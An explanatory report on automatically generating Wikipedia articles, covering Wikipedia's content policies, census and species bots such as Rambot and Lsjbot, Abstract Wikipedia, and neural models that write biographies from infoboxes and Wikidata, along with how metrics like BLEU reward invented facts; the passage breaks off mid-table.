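# Automatic generation of Wikipedia articles: methods, evaluation and lessons for judging long AI-written text

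## What the task is and what Wikipedia requires of an article

Automatic generation of Wikipedia articles means using computer programs to write entries for Wikipedia, the volunteer-written online encyclopedia, or similar entries. The practice is almost as old as Wikipedia, which opened in 2001. Wikipedia's first bot, a program that edits pages by itself, made articles from United States census results. Later researchers assembled articles from passages on the web, trained neural networks on existing articles and, in recent years, had large language models search for sources and cite them. Much of this work is a response to a shortage of labour. *Machines in the Margins* (Reeves and Simperl, 2025), a review of 51 studies of automatic writing for Wikipedia, cites research in which more than half of all articles showed no gain in quality over their lifetime.

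### From a title to an article

The full task is to write an article suitable for Wikipedia, starting from only a title. Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) formally define this task in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* for STORM, their system for making a language model research a topic before writing about it. Given a topic *t*, but no outline or reading list, the program must find a set of references *R* and write an article *S* = *s*₁*s*₂…*s*ₙ in which each sentence *s*ᵢ cites documents from *R*.

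Most earlier researchers set an easier task. Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, gave a neural network the title and a set of documents and had it write the text, mainly the opening section. Others supplied the outline or wanted only a paragraph. In Shao and colleagues' comparison, only one earlier system aimed to produce a full article without being given an outline or references. Sauper and Barzilay (2009) described that system in *Automatically Generating Wikipedia Articles*, and it covered two categories of subject. These differences matter when comparing two systems' scores. If a program is given the pages a human editor cited, its score doesn't show whether it would have found them itself.

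In this report, "could stand in Wikipedia" means that an article's content meets Wikipedia's standards, not that Wikipedia would allow it. English Wikipedia's editors have barred text written by language models from new and existing articles, as Adair (2026) reported in March in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

### The parts of an article

Reeves and Simperl use the article on Hanger Lane, a London Underground station, to show the usual layout. An article opens with the lead, a summary of the main points that should make sense on its own, followed by the body, which is divided into sections with headings. The infobox, beside the lead, is a small table of basic facts. Hanger Lane's has a picture, the location, opening dates and passenger numbers. Words in the text link to other articles. The page ends with the list of references, often a navbox (a table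 of links to related articles), and the categories, which group the article with similar ones, such as "Railway stations in Great Britain opened in 1947".

Each part poses a different problem for a program. One group of researchers counted more than 1,800 styles of infobox, so a program has to choose a suitable one before filling it in. A navbox is useful only if it leaves out most of the possible links. A reference must appear beside a claim that it supports.

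In research on generating Wikipedia articles, "article" nearly always means running text under headings. None of the 51 studies in Reeves and Simperl's review, all from 2014 or later, describes a system that produced every part of an article. When researchers said they generated full articles, Reeves and Simperl found that the output consisted of headings, section text and links, plus an image in one case. For example, one program generated Hindi articles about scientists that were at least 500 words long. The published sample had a picture and a reference, but only one section and no infobox, navbox or categories. Reeves and Simperl think a developer could cover the whole page by combining existing methods. Shao and colleagues also kept only the plain text of the human-written articles in their test set, leaving out tables and pictures.

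### The rules on content

Three core policies govern what an article may contain: verifiability, neutral point of view and no original research. Editors must also respect copyright, and a separate notability guideline determines which subjects get an article.

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that everything in an article comes from a reliable published source. Whoever adds material must attach an inline citation, a reference placed at the statement itself, to every quotation, to anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge, and to contentious statements about people who are living or recently dead. The information must appear explicitly in the cited source. Even an editor who is certain of a fact must find a published source for it. This is difficult for language models, which can produce a correct sentence from their training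 data without having a source to cite.

The rule also allows an editor to write that Paris is the capital of France without citing anything, because sources plainly exist and nobody will object. Shao and colleagues' formal task is stricter in this respect, since it requires a citation for each sentence.

Reliable sources are independent publications with a reputation for checking facts, such as scholarly journals, university textbooks and established newspapers. Personal blogs, forum posts and most other self-published material do not qualify, nor do Wikipedia and sites that copy it. Reeves and Simperl found that existing Wikipedia content was the most common input in the studies they reviewed. A program can use this content to summarise an article or suggest a category for it, but not as evidence for new text.

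Screening web pages for reliability is hard to automate because a source's reliability depends on the claim it supports. A newspaper that is a good source on the arts may be a poor one on medicine. STORM's developers based its filter on Wikipedia's guideline. Bayer, who reviewed the system in *STORM* for the Wikipedia community's newspaper *The Signpost*, looked at the code and found that the filter removes only sources that Wikipedia's editors have listed as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. All other sources get through, which Bayer found to be a significant limitation when trying the system.

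Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires an article to give each view space roughly in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, and to attribute disputed opinions to the people who hold them. An article about a company can therefore break the rule even if every sentence is true, for example by giving four paragraphs to a minor lawsuit and one to the company's business. Sources may also be partisan, and a program that faithfully paraphrases a partisan source will carry its slant into the article unless a later step corrects it.

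Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids new conclusions as well as new facts. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may not write "A and B, therefore C" unless a reliable source has made that argument about the subject. In the policy page's example, a sentence that mentions the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace alongside the 160 wars since its creation implies that it has failed, but adding "only" before "160 wars" makes the same facts imply success. Routine arithmetic is allowed, so a bot may divide a town's population by its area. Language models are more likely than bots to break this rule, because it is easy in fluent prose to join adjacent facts with "because" or "as a result" when no source connects them. The Wikipedia editors who assessed STORM's articles complained of such invented connections.

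Because of copyright, editors should put what they take from a source into their own words. Rewording does not count as original research as long as the substance stays the same. The task is difficult for a machine largely because it has to change a source's wording without changing its meaning. Programs that copy sentences avoid the risk of changing the meaning, but Reeves and Simperl note that such text has disappeared from Wikipedia because it reproduced copyrighted material.

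Before an article is written, its subject should meet Wikipedia's notability guideline. A subject normally merits its own article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth. A newspaper's passing remark that Bill Clinton played at school in a jazz band called Three Blind Mice does not count as coverage of the band. The guideline exists partly because an editor with too little published material could write only a few sentences. Studies that take their titles from existing Wikipedia articles, as those by Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues did, do not test whether a program can recognise a subject that should have no article.

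### Two kinds of input and two ways of writing

A program can start from structured records or from source documents. A structured record, such as a census row or an infobox, stores facts as fields and values. Wikidata, a database run alongside Wikipedia, is the largest store of such records for this purpose. Each fact in it has a subject, a property and a value: *Earth*, *instance of*, *terrestrial planet*. With such a record, the program does not have to work out which number is the population, and the same record can feed articles in many languages. But a record holds only what somebody entered, and there may be little evidence behind it. Reeves and Simperl put the share of Wikidata entries with links to outside evidence at roughly 10%.

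Source documents are ordinary texts, such as news reports, books and web pages. They contain the explanations and disputes that records leave out, along with much that is irrelevant, repeated or wrong.

A program can write from source documents extractively, by copying sentences or phrases, or abstractively, by composing new ones. Suppose a newspaper reported in March 1998, "The Corran Point light, which had guided ships since 1871, went dark for the last time on Friday," and a heritage register describes the same lighthouse as a brick tower 24 metres high. An extractive program might copy the newspaper's sentence unchanged, including "on Friday", though a reader years later could not tell which Friday. An abstractive program might write, "Corran Point lighthouse is a 24-metre brick tower that operated from 1871 to 1998." This sentence suits an encyclopedia better and draws on both sources.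 But the same program could just as easily have added that the light closed because shipping had declined, a claim found in neither source.

### Four steps

Whatever the input, a person or system has to find material, choose what to use, put it in order and write it up. Choosing can mean narrowing down a lot of text. In the data Liu and colleagues collected, the median lead section was 78 words long, while the search results for an article had a median length of about 49,000 words.

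For the early bots, a programmer did nearly all of this in advance by choosing the database, the fields and a template of fixed sentences, and the program only filled in the blanks. Systems that work from web passages automate more. Sauper and Barzilay used a search engine to find pages, derived an order of topics from human-written articles in the same domain, trained extractors to choose a passage for each topic, and copied those passages into the article. Liu and colleagues gathered the documents themselves and used a ranking formula to choose paragraphs. A trained neural network then determined the order and wording of the article together as it wrote.

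Language models can take part in all four steps. In STORM, the model writes questions and search queries, condenses the results into answers, drafts and revises an outline, and then writes each section from the documents that best match its headings. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ties the middle steps more closely to the evidence. Its program extracts small units of information from web pages, sorts them into a hierarchy like a Wikipedia article's, and writes from that hierarchy, linking each sentence to the units it draws on.

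Dividing the task into steps makes faults easier to trace. If an article lacks the lighthouse's closing date, the search may have missed the newspaper, or the program may have found the newspaper but discarded the sentence with the date, or kept the sentence but not used it. A single score for the finished text does not distinguish between these cases.

### Three questions for any evaluation

Wikipedia tests whether a reliable source supports a claim, which is related to whether the claim is true but not the same. Researchers therefore measure several things when they assess an article's accuracy. Citation support is whether the cited page backs the sentence that cites it. Factual precision is the share of an article's separate claims that a chosen body of evidence supports. If a newspaper misprinted 1877 as 1871, an article that cited it for the date would have perfect citation support and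 still be wrong.

Coverage is the share of what an article should say that it does say, and deciding what it should say is difficult. Experimenters commonly use a human-written article on the same subject as the standard, although that article may have gaps of its own. Coverage needs to be measured together with factual accuracy, because a program can avoid nearly every error by writing very little. For example, an article consisting only of the sentence "Corran Point lighthouse is a lighthouse" would get full marks for factual precision.

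To be usable as an encyclopedia article, a generated text must also meet the remaining rules, which require balance and independent wording, forbid conclusions that the sources do not draw, and cover the parts of the page besides the text. An editor can judge these things, but a count of shared words does not measure them. Reeves and Simperl object that researchers have relied heavily on such counts, with 44 of the 51 studies using automatic scoring and four using experienced Wikipedia editors as judges. A generated text may share most of its vocabulary with the human-written article and still be unfit to publish, for instance because it copies whole sentences from a newspaper.

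## Bots and templates that turn database records into articles

The first programs to write Wikipedia articles were bots that copied values from a database into sentences a person had written in advance. Each language edition of Wikipedia is a separate encyclopedia with its own editors and rules, and in a few editions bots have started nearly all the articles.

### How a template works

Suppose a census table contains this row for an invented town:

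| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Harlow Ferry |
| Type | town |
| County | Dunmore County |
| State | Ohio |
| Population, 2000 | 4,180 |
| Population, 1990 | 3,800 |
| Area | 38 km² |

The programmer's template has slots for these values and a condition for using each sentence:

- Always: "{Name} is a {type} in {county}, {state}."
- If there is a population for 2000: "It had {population} residents in the 2000 census."
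- If there is also an area: "The population density was {population ÷ area} people per square kilometre."
- If there are populations for both years: "The population had {risen/fallen} by {change}% since 1990."

The bot fills the slots, does the arithmetic and picks "risen" because 4,180 is more than 3,800:

> Harlow Ferry is a town in Dunmore County, Ohio. It had 4,180 residents in the 2000 census. The population density was 110 people per square kilometre. The population had risen by 10% since 1990.

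Suppose that whoever typed the table dropped a digit and entered the population as 418. The article repeats that figure and gives a density of 11 people per square kilometre and a population fall of 89% since 1990. Three of its four sentences are wrong, and because they agree with one another, a reader who doesn't know the town has little reason to doubt them. If the bot instead reads the wrong column, every article it writes has the same mistake.

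A missing value does less harm if the programmer has planned for it. If the area is missing, the bot leaves out the density and the rest still reads well. But the first sentence doesn't check for missing values, so a blank county produces "a town in , Ohio". Some databases also store a missing number as zero, and a template that doesn't allow for this reports a town with no residents.

Errors caused by ambiguous names are harder to catch. For example, Ohio might have two places named Harlow Ferry. If the programmer takes household incomes from a second table and matches the rows by name, the bot may give one town the other's income, even though both tables are correct.

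### Rambot and the US census

Rambot, a bot run by the editor Ram-Man, began creating articles about American towns on English Wikipedia in October 2002. According to reframe[Tech]'s *My Colleague the Robot* (2017), from a Bertelsmann Foundation project on algorithms, it added over 30,000 articles when the encyclopedia had 50,000. A guest on New Hampshire Public Radio put the growth at about 40% in roughly a week. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because the larger one includes later articles. For Concord, New Hampshire, Rambot supplied the city's area and its population in 2000.

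Errors in the government data led to more than 2,000 defective articles, around one in fifteen, which human editors had to deal with. Rambot's edits also swamped the public log of recent changes, and editors struggled to see what else was happening on the site. Some wanted to stop using bots altogether, at least for a time. The community eventually allowed bots under strict conditions, and a Bot Approvals Group now decides which ones may run on English Wikipedia.

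Rambot's defenders saw its articles as a starting point for human editors. An early Wikipedia discussion page about bots listed a well-formatted base for contributors as one benefit, and gave the article on Newton, Massachusetts, as an example of what editors had since added. This argument depends on there being people who know the town and want to write about it. English Wikipedia had many such people, but the editions where bots later did most of the writing did not.

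### From Volapük to Cebuano

Volapük is a constructed language from the nineteenth century with perhaps 200 speakers. In 2007 Sérgio Meira, an editor of the Volapük Wikipedia, set out to attract new learners by making the edition grow as fast as possible. He took the idea from the American town articles and wrote programs that pasted data into sentences he had already translated, mainly for towns in France, Italy and the United States. The edition grew from about 5,000 articles in June to more than 110,000 in November, passing the Arabic and Korean editions. Other Wikipedia editors proposed closing it, and then proposed removing everything the bots had written. Both proposals failed, but by 2022 editors had deleted most of the bot articles.

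Lsjbot, built by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, applied the method on a much larger scale. Phiddian (2025) describes how it works in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*. Johansson gave the bot a few hundred sentence templates, and it checks what information its databases hold on each subject. An article about lions might open with "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family", with "lion", "mammal" and "cat" in the slots. The bot also adds an infobox, categories and links, according to Vice's *The World's Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. Most later research systems have not attempted to produce this much of the page.

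Johansson ran Lsjbot in Swedish, Waray and, above all, Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines with about 20 million speakers. Cebuano is his wife's native language, and she helped write the templates. *Bot-created Wikipedia articles covered in the Wall Street Journal* (The ed17, 2014) repeats the newspaper's figures for the bot's output, 2.7 million articles in total and 10,000 on a good day. The Cebuano edition had about 30,000 articles at the end of 2012, a million in July 2014 and five million in August 2017, when it became the second-largest Wikipedia after English.

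| Edition, late 2026 | Articles | Active users | Articles per active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6,116,266 | 245 | about 25,000 |
| Waray | about 1,267,000 | 80 | about 15,800 |
| Volapük (after deletions) | 58,898 | 47 | about 1,250 |

Bots started nearly all of the articles on the Cebuano Wikipedia. If each of its 245 active users checked ten articles a day, they would need almost seven years to check every article once.

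Phiddian reports that volunteers found grammatical errors in many Cebuano pages, and sometimes factual ones, because of imperfect translation. Johansson is not fluent in Cebuano, and a mistake in one of his sentences appears in every article where the bot uses it. Irvin Sto. Tomas, a member of the Philippine Wikimedia community, told Phiddian that a small group has been improving the pages, partly by working with Johansson on the bot, but that the job is too big for volunteers alone.

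Many of the articles were also of little use to the people most likely to read them. In the last two months of 2006, well before Lsjbot, the Cebuano edition grew from 1,400 articles to about 13,500, largely because another bot was adding French municipalities. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine-language editions, found this embarrassing because the edition had hardly anything on subjects that mattered to Cebuano speakers. It still had little on such subjects after Lsjbot's first years. In July 2015, almost 96% of its articles were about species and another 3% about towns and communities, leaving under 1% for people, history and everything else.

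Lim nevertheless thinks that Johansson acted in Wikipedia's interest and that editors should not reject automation outright. When somebody proposed deleting the whole Cebuano edition in 2018, the Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed it, and the proposal failed. Defenders argue partly that a small language would otherwise have no encyclopedia article on most rivers or beetles, and that a database's coverage doesn't depend on what volunteers find interesting. Heather Ford, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, and her colleagues compared how the two largest editions, English and Cebuano, cover Australian places. English Wikipedia gave more attention to cities and less to natural features than the database-generated Cebuano articles did.

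Johansson also hoped that a large encyclopedia would attract enough readers and editors to improve it. That did not happen, and he gave this as one reason for retiring Lsjbot, which has been largely inactive since 2021. Another reason was the dispute over the bot. The Swedish community first agreed to it and then changed its mind, while Waray editors could not reach a consensus.

### What the article counts measured

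Wikipedia's editions are usually ranked by number of articles, and by that measure Cebuano is ahead of German and French. Phiddian estimates that the Cebuano edition gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, compared with about 2 million for Tagalog and more than 100 million for English. Yet Cebuano has about 120 times as many articles as Tagalog. Lim blames the low use of all Philippine-language editions on the colonial devaluing of local languages. That is probably part of the explanation, but it does not account for the gap between Cebuano and Tagalog. The number of speakers doesn't account for it either, because Tagalog has more speakers than Cebuano but far fewer than twenty times as many.

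A study by Marta Alet and Diego Saez-Trumper similarly found that seven editions in constructed or simplified languages, including Volapük, behaved in proportion to the size of their communities, according to the abstract in The Signpost (2026). They recommended adding more and better content to help the editions grow, but the Cebuano evidence suggests that more content does little without people to maintain it.

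Lim describes a "race to the bottom" in which editors of other Philippine-language editions competed with Cebuano Wikipedia on the number of articles. Tagalog Wikipedia reached about 80,000 articles, but its editors have since halved that number by removing short ones.

Wikipedia's statisticians have a second measure, "depth", which is meant to reflect how much collaborative work goes into an edition. For an edition with *E* edits, *A* articles and *N* other pages, such as discussion pages, it is

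depth = (*E* / *A*) × (*N* / *A*) × (*N* / (*A* + *N*)).

The Waray edition has a depth of about 4.3, calculated from its 7.7 million edits, 1.27 million articles and 1.6 million other pages, while Tagalog's is 143. Depth exposes an edition full of pages that nobody has edited since a bot created them, but it can easily rise without the articles improving. After editors deleted the bot articles from the Volapük edition, its depth rose from 15 to 277 in six months, even though the remaining articles need not have changed.

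Meira proposed a better way to rank Wikipedia editions in November 2007, during the argument over his bot. It compares the length of their articles on a fixed list of subjects that every edition should cover. Adding 100,000 articles about towns doesn't raise an edition's score, but longer articles on the listed subjects do, even if they are inaccurate.

### Longer articles from richer records: scientists in Hindi

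Lsjbot's articles were short partly because its databases held little about each species or river. Aditya Agarwal and Radhika Mamidi, of the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, tried to produce fuller articles in Hindi from Wikidata, which has many more fields for a well-known person. They downloaded records for nearly 30,000 scientists, kept the 17,000 who had no Hindi article, and selected the 20 to 25 most useful fields (Agarwal, 2024, *Automatic Generation of Hindi Wikipedia Pages*).

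They then wrote 11 sentence patterns that each combine at least three fields, such as occupation, date of birth and place of birth. If a scientist's record lacks one of these fields, the program uses one of about 80 patterns for two fields or about 60 for a single field. The program first describes the person's profession and birth, then education and awards, and finally family and death.

Missing data causes more trouble in Hindi than in English, because Hindi verb endings can depend on a person's gender and on whether the person is alive. If there was no date of death, the program treated the scientist as living. When a spouse's gender was not recorded, Agarwal used software that guesses it from the name. If that failed, the article kept both endings, separated by a slash, and readers had to work out which was right. The program also attached facts to the wrong people when scientists shared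 a name and an occupation, until Agarwal corrected the matching.

Johansson told Phiddian that a template bot "doesn't invent anything", unlike a large language model. The Hindi templates are a partial counterexample. One pattern describes its subject as famous, whatever the record contains. Another puts the value for citizenship into a phrase that means "born in", so a physicist who emigrated to the United States and became a citizen would appear to have been born there, even though the Wikidata entry was correct. Such errors are easy to trace and fix because a person can read all 160 or so patterns, whereas neural models that learn to write from the same records have no such list to inspect.

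Agarwal recruited 20 people who spoke both Hindi and English to evaluate the articles. They read two articles on each of 50 scientists, one generated from templates and one translated from English by Wikipedia's built-in tool. Three people scored each article from 1 to 5 on words, sentences, discourse (how the parts of the text connect) and overall quality. The template article had the higher total score for 40 of the 50 scientists. In their summary, the researchers say that more than 70% of their articles were better in coherence, structure and readability.

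Agarwal gives full scores for eight scientists, and the template version won six of these comparisons by widely varying margins. Out of a maximum of 60 points, it won by 54 to 29 for the scholar Cassiano dal Pozzo but by only 42 to 41 for Nicolas Cabrera. It averaged 48, against about 41 for machine translation. More importantly, none of the four scales measured factual accuracy or coverage, so a template article could win while leaving out most of what the translated one contained. The translation tool also dates from 2023 or 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how templates would compare with current systems.

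### Abstract Wikipedia

Bayer notes that neither Agarwal's thesis nor the earlier paper with Mamidi mentions Abstract Wikipedia, a project of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. The project takes a similar approach but aims to cover many languages at once. Lsjbot needed a new set of sentences for each language. According to Abstract Wikipedia's *Frequently Asked Questions*, contributors write an article once in a language-neutral form, combining data from Wikidata with functions, small programs that turn the content into sentences. The functions are in Wikifunctions, a public library that volunteers can add to. The original Abstract Wikipedia plan calls the ones that produce text "renderers".

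For Harlow Ferry, the abstract article might contain an instruction to state what the place is and where it is, along with the Wikidata entries for the town, its type and Ohio. An English renderer would produce "Harlow Ferry is a town in Ohio." A Hindi renderer would put the verb at the end, in the right form. If somebody corrected the population in Wikidata, every language could use the new number. A wrong number could also reach every language, and a faulty renderer would get the same kind of sentence wrong in every article in its language.

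The linguist and computer scientist Aarne Ranta tested the idea with Grammatical Framework, a programming language for writing grammars. Programmers use it to define the meaning of a sentence separately from the rules for expressing it in English, Finnish or Hindi. Ranta's trial was an experiment in organising the work. It showed how languages could share much of the code, and how programmers could maintain the grammar while authors with other skills supplied the content. Ranta estimated that the full project would be at least a hundred times larger than any earlier use of language generation.

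Progress has been slow. The Foundation's board approved the project in 2020, and an editor in Wikifunctions' *Project chat* recalled that the Foundation had expected the first articles in 2023. The site opened around March 2026, but its articles appeared only on the project's own site and not in the language editions. Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's task tracker, describes this as an initial, local-only form. Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced that in May the team approached five possible pilot editions, Malayalam, Bengali, Dagbani, Arabic and Indonesian. The Foundation had also planned to track how many new articles the project produced. Wikimedia Phabricator shows that staff put this on hold on 1 May because they could not collect the data until language editions could take in abstract articles.

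By July the plan was to begin that integration between July and September, and some editors objected. In a formal request for comment, they debated whether to pause the rollout to more languages, close the project or make the Foundation more open about it. Editors also argued on the Wikifunctions discussion page, where one wrote that if the project was too young to evaluate, it was too young to release, and another replied that the critics had misunderstood it. The request for comment was still open in August, when The Signpost (2026) headed its report on the dispute with the opening of the project's article about itself: "Abstract Wikipedia is a Wikimedia wiki in Wikimedia community." The Foundation said it was confident in its approach to generating text and expected quality to improve, but conceded that its documentation and progress reports were hard to navigate.

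## Neural models that write from infoboxes and Wikidata

A template bot can produce only the sentences that somebody has written for it. From about 2016, researchers instead trained neural networks on existing articles paired with structured records. A neural network is a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples, and after training it can write sentences for records that were not among those examples. This removed the need to write templates, but the sentences often contained facts that were not in the records.

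### From fields to a sentence

*Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) describes an early system that writes the opening sentence of a biography from the person's infobox. For example, the infobox for an invented painter might list the name Clara Voss, the birth year 1850, the birthplace Elmstad and the occupation painter.

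The program first labels each word with its field and its position in that field, counted from both ends. "Voss" becomes (name, 2, 1) because it is the second word from the start of the name and the first from the end. These labels let the network learn, for example, that a bracket and a birth date usually follow the last word of a name. The network turns every word and label into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It also receives a summary of all the fields and words in the infobox. Field names are enough to tell a politician from an athlete, but basketball and hockey players have similar fields, and only team and league names distinguish them.

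The network then writes one word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word *w*ₜ a probability, using the ten words before it (*c*ₜ), their labels (*z*), and the fields and words of the whole infobox (*g*). The probability of a sentence *s* is the product of these steps:

P(*s*) = ∏ₜ P(*w*ₜ | *c*ₜ, *z*, *g*)

During training, the program adjusts the network to make the human-written sentences as probable as possible. When writing, it keeps the five most promising partial sentences at each step, then outputs the most probable complete sentence.

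Rare names need a separate mechanism. The biographies contain more than 400,000 different words, but the network's vocabulary holds only the 20,000 most frequent, so "Voss" and "Elmstad" would probably be missing. The network therefore also scores positions in the infobox, such as "second word of the name". A word's total score is its vocabulary score plus its infobox score, which is zero for words that are not in the infobox. If "second word of the name" scores highest, the program copies the word in that position, so the same network can handle any surname.

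Lebret and colleagues trained and tested the system on WikiBio, a dataset they made from 728,321 biographies in the September 2015 English Wikipedia. They used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The average infobox has about 20 fields and 53 words. The average opening sentence has 26 words, about a third of which also appear in the infobox. Many of the others are words like "was" and "an", but some state facts.

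The researchers scored the output mainly with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written one, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Their baseline, a statistical model that counts five-word sequences and has slots for infobox words, scored 19.8. A network with labels but no copying scored 4.2. Adding copying raised this to 26.6, and adding the summary of the whole infobox raised it to 34.7.

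The sentences generated about Frederick Parker-Rhodes show how the summary helped. He was an English linguist, computer scientist and expert on fungi, but his infobox did not state an occupation. The baseline called him a cricketer. The network without the summary called him an Australian rules footballer who had played for Carlton, because it defaulted to the most common occupation for a dead person. With the full summary, it called him a British computer scientist known for his work in computational linguistics, which is close. The researchers acknowledged that their training method had no special penalty for false facts. It penalized a wrong nationality no more than a wrong "a" or "the".

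### One-sentence biographies from Wikidata

Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017), in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, used Wikidata entries instead of infoboxes. They took the 15 most common kinds of fact, wrote each person's facts as a single line, and treated the task as translation from that line into English. The training set covered 401,742 people with at least six facts each. To make the sentences match the facts more closely, the researchers added a second network to reconstruct the facts from the sentence, and trained the two networks together.

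The researchers compared both versions with a set of templates. Crowd workers chose between pairs of sentences about 82 people, and the researchers manually checked the facts in sentences about 50 people.

| Source of the sentence | BLEU | Preferred to Wikipedia's sentence | Stated facts that match Wikidata | Wikidata facts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 21.1 | 39% | 100% | 74% |
| Network | 33.1 | 13% | 96% | 55% |
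| Network trained to recover facts | 41.0 | 40% | 93% | 62% |
| Wikipedia | – | – | 81% | 61% |

Systems with higher BLEU scores agreed less with Wikidata. The templates had the lowest score and made no errors against Wikidata, while the network with the highest score made the most. BLEU was also a poor predictor of crowd raters' preferences. The raters preferred the templates to the plain network for 65% of the people described, although the templates scored 12 points lower. They preferred the better network to the templates for 62%, so they placed some value on its fluency.

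For one entry, two false sentences got higher BLEU scores than a true one. Wikidata described Joseph "Flip" Nuñez as a jazz musician, and the template repeated this and scored 15.0. The plain network called him a jazz trumpeter and the better network called him a jazz drummer, and each scored 29.1. According to Wikipedia, he was a pianist. The two false sentences shared more of Wikipedia's phrasing, and the wrong instrument lowered their scores only a little.

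### Summaries for small Wikipedias

English biographies are an easy case because a network can learn from hundreds of thousands of them. In *Learning to Generate Wikipedia Summaries for Underserved Languages from Wikidata*, Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues (2018) trained a similar network to write opening sentences in Arabic and Esperanto for articles on any kind of subject. Their dataset had 255,741 Arabic sentences and 126,714 Esperanto ones. The network converts each Wikidata fact about the subject into a list of numbers, combines the lists, and generates the sentence from the result.

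For rare names, the program learns to write the property instead of its value. In training, the Esperanto sentence "Floridia estas komunumo de Italio" (Floridia is a municipality of Italy) becomes "Floridia estas komunumo de {country}", and the program later looks up the country in Wikidata. If an entry has several values for the property, the program picks one at random.

On the test articles, the network had BLEU scores of 39.5 in Arabic and 35.0 in Esperanto. The strongest baseline, which reused the sentence from the most similar training entry with the names changed, scored 32.5 and 32.4, so the network was only slightly ahead in Esperanto. The property slots added less than half a point in either language. But Kaffee, Vougiouklis and Simperl report in *Using Natural Language Generation to Bootstrap Missing Wikipedia Articles* that the network had the vocabulary to reproduce 44.5% of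 the existing Esperanto sentences with the slots, up from 3.7% without them.

The researchers also ran the English opening sentences through Google Translate, which scored 9.1 in Arabic and 0.2 in Esperanto. They attributed these scores to differences in style between the Wikipedias. The scores are weak evidence against translation, because style can hardly explain such a large gap between the two languages, and a good translation in different words would also score badly.

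In *Mind the (Language) Gap*, Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues (2018) recruited 27 readers for each language. The readers rated 60 sentences for fluency, from 0 to 6, and said whether each could come from Wikipedia. Half of the sentences were generated, a quarter came from Wikipedia, and a quarter came from news sites.

| Sentences | Fluency, Arabic | Could be Wikipedia, Arabic | Fluency, Esperanto | Could be Wikipedia, Esperanto |
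|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4.7 | 77% | 4.5 | 69% |
| Wikipedia | 4.6 | 74% | 4.9 | 84% |
| News | 5.3 | 35% | 4.2 | 52% |

Arabic readers took the generated sentences for Wikipedia text about as often as they did real Wikipedia sentences, but nobody rated the sentences for accuracy. The samples were also small. Only five Arabic readers and three Esperanto readers rated more than half of the sentences, and the typical Esperanto reader rated one.

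A smaller group of editors, seven for Arabic and eight for Esperanto, started articles from the generated sentences. They reused all or part of 79% of the sentences in one language and 93% in the other. The later paper gives the number of editors as 54, but that is the number of readers.

In September 2018 the researchers interviewed ten experienced editors from six Wikipedias. Each editor saw a page about Marrakesh like those of ArticlePlaceholder, a tool that 14 small Wikipedias use to show Wikidata facts where an article is missing. A summary sentence stood at the top. The editors then wrote two or three sentences of their own, and the researchers measured reuse as

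reuse = words in copied runs ÷ words in the summary sentence

and ignored runs of one or two words. A score above 0.66 counted as "wholly derived". Eight editors passed that mark, the other two reused part of the sentence, and the average was 0.77.

This result is weaker evidence about the network than it seems, because only the Arabic sentence, which four of the ten editors saw, came from the network. The other six editors, who worked in five other languages, were reusing human writing. The researchers had taken the real opening sentence from Wikipedia and removed up to two words, to imitate the gaps the network leaves for names it can't produce.

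The Arabic sentence was also wrong, placing Marrakesh in the north of Morocco instead of the centre. An editor who lived in Marrakesh missed the error even while translating the sentence aloud for the interviewer. The Hebrew editor, who was given one of the imitation sentences, found it "so well written that I didn't even bother to verify" it. None of the ten editors noticed the markers for missing words until the interviewer pointed them out, and three kept the whole sentence, including the marker, in their own text. High reuse can therefore mean that editors trusted a fluent sentence without checking it.

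### Why the networks invent facts

Much of the invention comes from training data in which the article states facts that the infobox lacks. Suppose the Wikipedia article on Clara Voss opens, "Clara Voss (born 1850 in Elmstad) was a painter, the daughter of a miller." The infobox has no field for her father's trade. The editor found that fact in a biography, which is not part of the network's input.

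If thousands of training sentences mention a father's trade in this way, the network learns that such a phrase often follows the occupation. It cannot infer the trade from the record, so it learns which trades are common instead. For a new person it may then write "the son of a farmer" because farmers are frequent in the training text, and this guess scores well under its training objective.

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, call this mismatch between text and data "divergence". They had three crowd workers compare each of 1,100 WikiBio sentences with its infobox, and by majority vote 62% of the sentences contained information the infobox did not support. The figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer. Later datasets that pair data with text automatically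 have the same problem. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, cite counts of 0.69 unsupported names or other entities per text in one such dataset and 0.84 in another.

Divergence also distorts the scoring. Compare two generated sentences with the human one about Voss:

- Faithful: "Clara Voss (born 1850 in Elmstad) was a painter."
- Invented: "Clara Voss (born 1850 in Elmstad) was a painter, the daughter of a farmer."

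The human sentence has 14 words, excluding punctuation. All nine words of the faithful sentence match it, but BLEU penalises texts shorter than the human one, so the faithful sentence scores 57. The invented sentence matches 13 of the 14 words and scores 92. A developer who chose between two systems by BLEU would pick the one that makes up who a person's father was.

Dhingra and colleagues give a similar example with a real infobox, which lists Michael Dahlquist as a drummer born in Seattle. Wikipedia's text describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the infobox doesn't mention. They scored three possible sentences with BLEU, ROUGE (another measure of shared wording) and their own measure, PARENT.

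| End of the sentence | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
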